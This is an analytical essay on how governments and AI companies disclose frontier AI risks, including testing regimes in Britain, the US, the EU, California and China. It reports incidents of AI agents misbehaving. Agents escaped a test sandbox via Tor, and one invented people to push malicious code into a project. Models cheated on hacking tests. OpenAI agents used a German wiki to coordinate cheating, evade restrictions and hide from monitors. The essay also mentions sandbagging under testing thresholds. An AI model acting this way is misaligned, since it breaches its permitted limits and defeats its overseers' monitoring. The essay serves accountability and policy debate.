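The government's actions that autumn were also less dismissive than the posts. Later in September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that he had already ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The government declares on the home page of its new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race and intends to win it.

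CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Before the name change, the administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has since run both organisations. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

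On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the version ABC News carried, attributes this to two former government officials who would not be named because they wanted to protect current staff. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

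The evidence for this arrangement is thin, since it comes from two unnamed sources, but the arrangement may have left few documents because it was informal. The sources described a reporting line and did not say that anyone had changed a finding. However, the centre's evaluations are unpublished, so outsiders could not tell if anyone had.

The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The request is odd because Trump has called those risks a hoax. It could mean that his views are less settled than his posts suggest, or that his staff wanted an answer to the criticism. The report gives the administration an occasion to say publicly what it thinks the dangers are.

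### What officials think in private

The best evidence of officials' private views concerns hacking. Trump's order tells the NSA to find out which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, which implies that some do. CSIS notes that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been raising potential threats with AI developers for months before the order. This evidence and the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI are enough to call AI-assisted hacking a known risk. Officials talk openly about the danger but withhold their measurements of it. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* describes Cairncross explaining publicly how he meant to deal with it without writing new rules.

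The administration's AI plan of July 2025 also warned publicly that frontier AI might create new risks by helping people make biological weapons. But the June order does not mention these risks, and only the Journal's unnamed sources linked them to the halt in publication.

Almost nothing is known about whether officials believe AI systems might escape human control. The government has evidence to consider, because the attack on Hugging Face was public and Vance had said in general terms that he was concerned. But no leaked memo or recording shows an adviser telling Trump that the danger was real before he called it a hoax. By contrast, his interviews with Bob Woodward later proved that he knew the coronavirus was more dangerous than he said publicly in 2020. Without similar evidence about AI, nobody can say whether he was lying in his posts, withholding doubts or giving his honest opinion.

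The NSA's benchmark results and the centre's evaluations since June are the documents most likely to settle the question. They may contain alarming findings, or show that the models are less capable than their makers fear, in which case publishing them would have helped the president's argument.

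## What do other governments tell the public about frontier AI?

Britain tests frontier AI models and publishes many of the results, including some that embarrass the companies and the testers. The European Union and California require companies to report serious incidents but keep most of what they learn confidential. Chinese authorities write openly about AI's dangers in general but publish little about particular models.

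| Public body | Does it test models? | Does it publish results? | Must companies report incidents to it? | What does it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Yes, before release only if companies agree | Often, including for named models | No | Whatever it or ministers choose to publish |
| The EU's AI Office | It has the power to | It has no duty to | Yes | A list of the models under the strictest rules |
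| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | It has none | Yes | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| The Cyberspace Administration of China | It reviews services before they open to the public | It names the services that pass | Yes, for cybersecurity incidents | General statements of risk |

### What Britain's institute publishes

The British government published its first report on the risks of frontier AI in October 2023, drawing partly on intelligence assessments, according to *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The following month it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. For two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Exceptions included evaluations of one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, which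 it conducted jointly with its American counterpart and published in late 2024.

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests on more than 30 systems. Models could complete half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, the success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though no model had been seen attempting this without being asked.

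The institute combined results from different models and did not compare companies, so readers could learn how fast the technology was advancing but not which company's model was weakest. It left out details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and warned that its tests might underestimate what models can do. Some of the findings were well over a year old when they were published, and holding them back that long was a mild form of official silence.

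The AI Security Institute gave the public more specific information in 2026. It lists separate evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. The same month it published a joint assessment with CAISI, the American centre, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading American ones. CAISI had by then stopped publishing its own evaluations. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

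The AI Security Institute still withholds some of its methods and aims. It explains in its research agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to publish them all.

### The testers' own accident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents working on a simulated hacking exercise had gone onto the real internet to look for a solution. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute made the incident public about a week later.

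The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent of runs. But the behaviour was concentrated in one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and accounts for nine of the ten, so it went beyond its task about one time in five:

9 / 43 ≈ 21%

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. Readers can calculate this rate only because the institute published the number of runs for each model. The rate is a poor predictor of how the models behave elsewhere, because the institute had switched off the companies' filters against hacking. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, which makes the rate less reliable still.

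The institute also described its own errors. It had left internet access open without watching the agents as they worked, and had never told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. The institute found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) further analysed why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

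### Testing by permission

The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it has no right to see any model before release and relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models from then on. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're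 American companies" and was meant to secure American systems first. The official called it standing policy for every new frontier model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. "Refusal" may overstate how free the company was, since the US government had forced it to withdraw two models in June.

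Britain regained access within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

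The institute could still work without early access, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. It published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, four days after the Politico story. But findings made after release cannot change the decision to release, and only the company can turn off a model's safeguards to show what it can do without them.

### What British ministers say

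Ministers presented the trends report mainly as a credit to the country. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised to "cut through hype and misinformation" and offered the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. It named the subjects the institute had studied but gave none of the results. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, contrasted the institute's "hard numbers" with a debate driven by speculation. This was promotional, but unlike people eating beef during the BSE crisis in 1990, readers could look up the full findings.

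A year later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded much more worried. The AI Security Institute wrote to him on 29 November 2026, and he had the letter published the next day, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). In the four-page letter, the institute told him that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (AI Security Institute, 2026).

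Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He included the institute's admission that this was "highly uncertain", whereas ministers in the beef crisis had left out the Southwood group's warning. His own remarks went a little further than the letter, describing a "dangerous tipping point". He also said it was not "all doom" and he did not want to be alarmist, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

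The letter became public because Burnham wanted it to. It supported his plan for an international agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. A future prime minister who received an unwelcome letter could withhold it. One of Burnham's proposed principles is that developers should report incidents quickly and that the public should be told about risks. British law does not yet require AI developers to report incidents quickly. A cybersecurity bill before Parliament would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but that covers the victims of an attack, not a company whose model misbehaves in testing.

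### Incident reports in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their makers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the first report:

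- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

Hardly any of this has to reach the public. The Act puts what companies submit under confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets, among other things. Companies that signed the code agreed to publish summaries of their safety plans and risk assessments, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The EU's food law gives authorities a more direct duty to warn the public than any in the Act for general-purpose models. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a German website, and company officials reportedly knew for weeks before the press found out (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Even if OpenAI had told the AI Office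 at once, the Office could lawfully have kept the report from the public.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, which will show how many incidents companies reported without identifying the companies.

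The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of it requires injury, death or a catastrophe. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The British testing accident would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the agent deceived strangers rather than its developer.

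SB 53 is stronger on what companies themselves must tell the public. Large developers must publish their safety plans and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids developers, but not officials, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

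### What Chinese authorities publish

Chinese official documents discuss extreme risks from AI quite openly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, raises the possibility that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, also warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A Chinese leader could admit that the technology is dangerous without contradicting these documents.

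But the framework contains no test results. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public must pass a security assessment and register. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services, but not their assessment results. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model could not help someone build a weapon. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within an hour, and most other operators within four hours. These rules deal with attacks, leaks and breakdowns in general, and it is unclear whether they would cover a model that deceived its testers without breaking anything.

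In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of named Chinese and foreign models for several extreme risks, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". This shows that Chinese institutions can publish such work, but a laboratory's paper does not reveal what regulators know.

### Shared assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared public account of the evidence. Thirty nations agreed to support it at a 2023 summit in Britain. The British government commissioned it and housed its secretariat in what is now the AI Security Institute, according to DSIT, the British technology department. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

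The report reviews existing research and includes no model tests of its own. In the first edition, it said experts disagreed about whether AI could escape human control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister who quoted that passage honestly could not dismiss the danger or present it as a fact. But because the report relies on published work, it leaves out any finding that a government keeps secret.

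The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, a 40-member scientific panel on AI, in August 2025 to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. In September 2026 the panel warned against "apocalyptic" talk about AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026). But an engineer who had left Google DeepMind that July said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI. Bengio has also warned for years that AI could escape human control, so the panel's appeal for calm does not show that scientists agree the danger is small. Several heads of state also took a less calm view, issuing "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that September. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by demanding immediate limits on AI that improves itself.

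The panel's concern about tone was reasonable, since the American experiment on vaccines and autism found that officials can do harm by expressing more doubt than the evidence supports. But an appeal for facts over fear is also an argument for releasing test results, so it would be odd to use it to justify withholding them.

### Has publishing done any harm?

There is little sign that the British trends report, the news of the accident or the letter caused serious alarm, and there were no reports of panic. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in the Danish newspaper article *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, described the letter as sending a chill down people's spines, but that was an impression formed within two days. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public before and after any of these releases. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the accident was a stunt to show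 off how powerful the companies' models were.

It is harder to say whether publication makes companies less willing to cooperate with a government. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the institute had described the model's predecessor inventing people to plant malicious code. The two events could be connected, but the evidence favours the explanation the Americans gave, because their request also covered OpenAI and access later resumed. Both companies had also kept working with the institute on the investigation. No study has separated the effect of the institute's findings on investment from other influences. The British government itself added £500 million in its latest budget for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks.

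Harm to security would be the best reason for silence, but it is also the hardest harm to detect because attackers do not reveal where they got their ideas. Burnham said that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The rise followed a year of unusually open publishing, but a simpler explanation is that the models had become much better at hacking. Publishing a score on a secret test gives attackers little they can use. The institute took a greater risk in February 2026, when it published an automated method for getting past the strongest safeguards on AI models. No public evidence shows whether anyone has used the method to do harm.

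The British record is also a biased sample, because officials chose what to release and presumably held back what they thought dangerous. It shows that a government can publish named results and admit its own accidents without obvious damage, but not what would have happened if the institute had published the tasks it left out.

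## Do the earlier cases apply to frontier AI?

The earlier cases apply to frontier AI only in part. American officials have some of the same motives for silence as governments had over beef, fallout and mercury, and ordinary people again struggle to check what officials tell them. But private companies built this technology and hold most of the evidence about it, and their leaders talk about its dangers more loudly than most officials do. If companies don't tell a government what happened, it can leave people uninformed without hiding anything.

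### A race, a dual mandate and closed evidence

The nuclear weapons programmes are the closest comparison. Macmillan and the Atomic Energy Commission thought openness could make their countries lose their place in an arms race, and President Trump talks about AI and China in similar terms. People who take the dangers of AI seriously share this worry. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, he argued that any pause should be limited so that Chinese models would not gain an advantage.

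AI companies are also racing each other, which has no real parallel in the weapons programmes. A developer that reports an accident may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that most of the leading companies would gladly slow down a bit and accept government oversight if their rivals did the same.

A race justifies withholding information only if the information would help a rival. Soviet physicists would have learned almost nothing if Utah families had been told about the fallout in their milk. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory would learn little about building a better model from a report that an American model did not follow its instructions, but it would learn a great deal from the methods used to train that model.

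The government's dual mandate is a weaker parallel. The American testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, much as Japan's NISA answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But NISA regulated reactors, while the American centre can't approve or forbid a model. The Commerce Department also forced two American models off the market in June, which an agency concerned only with the industry's growth would be unlikely to do.

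Frontier AI also differs from the earlier cases in who built the technology. Governments ran the reactors at Windscale and Chernobyl and exploded the bombs in Nevada, so officials who kept quiet were often hiding their own mistakes. The American government did not build the frontier models, so it has less to be embarrassed about. That could change as it reviews more of them before release. If officials raise no objection to a model that later does serious damage, they will have their own reason to keep the review secret.

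The earlier cases most resemble frontier AI in how little the public can check. People today cannot test a model that its developer has not released, just as people in Utah could not measure the iodine in their milk. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that developers work with new models weeks before anybody else sees them, so they are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. Allen (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, but outsiders cannot examine the models to see whether these employees are right.

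### Warnings from the developers

AI developers have spoken about risk much more openly than Chisso, which hid its cat experiment, or TEPCO, which avoided the word "meltdown". On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that he agreed AI could kill humanity. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and he kept his job. Amodei published his essay that weekend, and in November he published a second one setting out what he wanted from AI legislation (Parks, 2026, *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*).

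Official reassurance is less likely to make people complacent about AI than it was about beef in 1990. When British ministers said beef was safe, the meat industry agreed, and a worried shopper had to look hard for a contrary view. A president who calls AI risk a hoax contradicts the people who make AI, and most of his audience has heard both sides.

But a company can warn about AI in general and still say nothing about its own accidents. According to Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. The day before, OpenAI had acknowledged an accident after journalists published the story. It had reportedly known about the accident for weeks.

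### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI gave many AI agents difficult research questions. The researchers who later traced the agents think OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post anything. The agents found that some old community websites accept edits through non-standard commands, and they used one of these, DseWiki, a little-visited German wiki for programmers, as a message board. In more than 15,000 edits they exchanged ways to cheat on their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting them in alphabetical order and directed the others to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

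Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who runs a small nonprofit called Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of misbehaving agents. About half of the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to a cloud service that the company sometimes uses. Similarly, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout in 1986 before Moscow had admitted to an accident.

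Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier but "kept it under wraps" while they dealt with the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Geo News carried the Reuters story as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). There is also circumstantial evidence, since the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

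OpenAI did not say when it found out. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. The evidence that the company knew before the story appeared is fairly strong, but the evidence about why it kept quiet comes from anonymous sources.

Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported similar traces on more than ten other websites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher had set up in 2008 (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). They described this activity as closer to spam than to hacking. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

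### When officials do not know either

OpenAI's silence about the wiki was corporate concealment, not official silence. No evidence has emerged that the American government knew about the wiki, and no American law required OpenAI to report it. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases, and according to Ryan the company refused to answer. If a White House spokesman had been asked the same question in August, he could have truthfully said that the government had no record of a similar case.

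The European Commission is in a more awkward position because it confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the story broke, the Commission knew about the incident and said nothing, as the law allowed. Otherwise, it had nothing to withhold. OpenAI may not have missed a deadline. The EU's code of practice sets time limits for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents does not fit neatly into either category.

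Public knowledge therefore depends on two decisions, one by the company and one by the government. Suppose that companies report half of their incidents to officials and that officials publish half of what they receive. The share that the public learns about through official channels is

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Even if officials published everything, the share would still be only half. People could have learned most of what they needed to know about fallout from the government's files, because the government had taken the measurements itself. Opening government files on AI would help much less unless companies also had to report.

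Minamata was partly similar, because Chisso kept its cat experiment from officials. But Japanese officials could sample the water and the fishermen's hair without the company's help. Investigators need an AI company's cooperation to study how a model behaved inside the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risk, to investigate. OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had only a few days in its offices, and their review covered roughly the week of the attack and left out a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

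David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Macmillan had admitted to a similar shortage of independent experts after the Windscale fire. Dependence does not always make reviewers timid, however. OpenAI's terms limited what Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, could see, but apparently did not soften her conclusions. She wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, Irwin reported.

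Voluntary disclosure has improved since. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) says that OpenAI was forced to acknowledge the wiki, whereas Anthropic and Meta voluntarily disclosed break-ins by their own agents. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company would investigate and disclose such behaviour and included six reports on incidents from the previous six months.

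The same day, 20 organisations told Senate leaders that companies controlled how much this kind of transparency revealed. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked for compulsory, independent audits. They have a point, because a company that chooses which incidents to publish also controls how common incidents seem. But compulsory reports that go only to a government would leave officials to choose which incidents the public hears about.

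### How far do experts disagree?

In 1989, British ministers could say that the scientists they had appointed thought the risk from beef was remote, but no minister can now cite a comparable consensus about the largest risks of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismisses both apocalyptic scenarios and forecasts that put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, warns that AI systems are getting smarter and that companies have an interest in telling people AI won't go rogue.

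A comparison with Fukushima shows how hard such forecasts are to use. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent over ten years and the same every year, the annual chance is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1%

This is about ten times the annual chance of a great tsunami at Fukushima, which was already too high to tolerate. But geologists had estimated the tsunami's frequency from layers of sand left by earlier waves. There are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation to count, so the 10 per cent is one informed person's judgement. An official who thinks it far too high may be right or may be sincerely mistaken. Withholding or playing down such a forecast is therefore much harder to condemn than hiding measurements of radioactivity in milk.

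Experts disagree about whether AI will permanently escape human control, but nobody disputes that agents have attacked Hugging Face. Agents that evade their developers' restrictions are therefore a known risk. The risk of human extinction is inferred from such incidents and from the pace of AI progress, and reasonable people reject that inference.

Officials can go wrong by letting a dispute over a larger question decide how they handle a smaller one. In Japan, they used a real dispute about which mercury compound caused the poisoning as an excuse to leave the fish on sale. Doubt about whether AI will cause extinction would be a similarly poor reason to say nothing about AI agents breaking into websites. An official who thought the extinction forecasts absurd could still tell the public about the break-ins and also publish the forecasts' weaknesses.

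### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think the companies' warnings are misleading. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. Tobacco companies answered unwelcome findings by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down catastrophes. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new tactic of talking about enormous future dangers so that politicians pay less attention to present ones.

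Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives among them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and false information in mind. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction and praising their voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed the extinction story worked.

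AI models improved dramatically between 2021 and 2023, so the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that people who had been watching them changed their minds. If companies were trying to avoid regulation, they only partly succeeded, because the AI Act now places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that may pose systemic risks.

In the German wiki case, OpenAI reportedly hid thousands of agents plotting on a website, which a company that wanted to frighten people about AI could have advertised. This seems to count against Kayser-Bril, but he might reply that warnings of a distant apocalypse make a developer's product seem immensely powerful, whereas a hobbyist spending hours cleaning up a vandalised wiki makes the developer look careless. That reply is persuasive, and it implies that people should pay more attention to companies' incident records than to their forecasts.

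Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry has imposed the story that AI will destroy humanity. From the opposite political direction, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The attack on Hugging Face happened whether or not the resignation was orchestrated.

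The journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that technologists get publicity from talk of bioterrorism and machine takeovers. This talk, he says, turns AI into a national security issue that officials consider too important for the public to meddle in. If he is right, exaggerated warnings help governments justify their silence. He is just as suspicious of people who dismiss the danger, such as LeCun and Andrew Ng, because they champion models that anyone can download, and a licensing law would hit those models hardest.

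Klippenstein prefers the judgement of American intelligence agencies. He accuses them of "threat inflation" on other subjects, yet their public threat assessment for 2026 mentions neither human extinction nor superintelligence. The Department of Homeland Security lists disinformation, cybercrime, extremism, chemical and biological knowledge, and attacks on AI systems. Most of these existed before AI.

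This evidence is weaker than it looks. The homeland security list dates from 2024, well before agents broke out of their tests, and the newer assessment says that humans must keep control of the machines. More importantly, a calm public document cannot show what the agencies think in private, because officials could have written it whether they saw little danger or were keeping quiet about a serious one.

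These critics give good reason not to take a company's word for how dangerous its models are, whether it says they are dangerous or safe. None of them shows that the warnings are false, since people can profit from saying something true. If the sceptics are right, independent test results would help them prove it, so they have as much reason as anyone to want governments to publish their evaluations.

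### Information that could help an attacker

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Others come merely from drawing attention to something, even if people could already find it.

Frontier AI creates hazards of both kinds. Working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards are dangerous in the same way as the virus sequence, because a criminal can use them at once. A report that a certain model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software contains no instructions, but criminals can learn from it which model to try. Such reports could also make the race worse, if a rival government reads that an American model can break into banks and decides it needs one too.

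These arguments for secrecy are better than any that officials could offer about beef or mercury. A farmer who learned that BSE might infect people could not use that knowledge to attack anyone. But hospitals need to know about the flaws as much as criminals do. Publishing a flaw before a repair exists gives attackers the advantage, but once a repair is available, silence mainly harms those who have not installed it.

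The argument that warnings draw attention to a danger also has a limit, because it applies to almost every warning. The Atomic Energy Commission could have said, correctly, that talking about milk drew attention to fallout. The argument is weaker still for AI when companies already advertise what their models can do, because a government that keeps quiet about an announced ability is mainly withholding its own opinion of it.

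### Thompson's test

The political theorist Dennis Thompson took up this kind of conflict in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can judge a policy only if they know about it, but some policies fail if everybody knows the details. Thompson argues that officials may keep the details secret if the public knows they are doing so, knows what kind of information is secret, and can debate the reasons. For example, drivers can argue and vote about whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where any of them is parked.

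Thompson's test is stricter than an older one from Immanuel Kant, which condemns actions whose guiding principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant's test is hypothetical, so it leaves room for actual secrecy. Officials can apply it without consulting the public. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff probably believed that most Americans would have endorsed their silence if they had understood the arms race, but Thompson's test would have required the staff to ask them.

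For frontier AI, the test gives different results for exploit details, test scores, thresholds and procedures. Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He accepts that evaluations should not share anything that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack, but wants narrow restrictions on that material instead of secrecy about the whole process.

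The case for secrecy is strongest for details of how to exploit a weakness. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Developers may be unable to fix some weaknesses in AI models that quickly, or at all, and a longer delay would then be reasonable. Officials could still say how many serious weaknesses they had found, what sort of harm each might allow and when they would next consider publishing the details.

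Test scores are less dangerous to publish. Knowing that a model completed half of a set of hacking tasks does not help anybody carry out one of them. A ranking of safeguards is more sensitive, because criminals could use it to choose which model to misuse, so officials could reasonably leave out the models' names until the companies had improved the weak safeguards. Officials should also keep the test questions secret, because developers who see them may train their models on them, and the scores would then be a poor measure of what the models can do elsewhere.

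A threshold is the level at which a model becomes subject to special review or restrictions. Londoño sees no justification for hiding the definition of a "covered model" or the criteria that evaluators use. The main objection is that a developer who knows the exact threshold could aim just below it, perhaps by making a model underperform in testing. Tax authorities face a similar problem, and they publish the tax rates but keep secret how they choose whom to audit. AI testers could likewise publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret. The EU already publishes the amount of computing power above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

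The case for secrecy is weakest for review procedures. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which office reviews a model, how long the review takes or whether a company can appeal, but companies that don't know these things are at a disadvantage to those that do. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent when the White House previewed its framework. Londoño adds that people may suspect cronyism whatever the outcome of a secret review. There is a stronger case for withholding the names of businesses that get early access, because attackers might target them, but publishing the rules for choosing those businesses carries no such risk.

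Secret tests can prompt a company to repair a model or help a government prepare for attacks, although the public cannot verify these benefits. Londoño goes too far when he says that a secret evaluation fails in its most basic purpose because it does nothing for trust.

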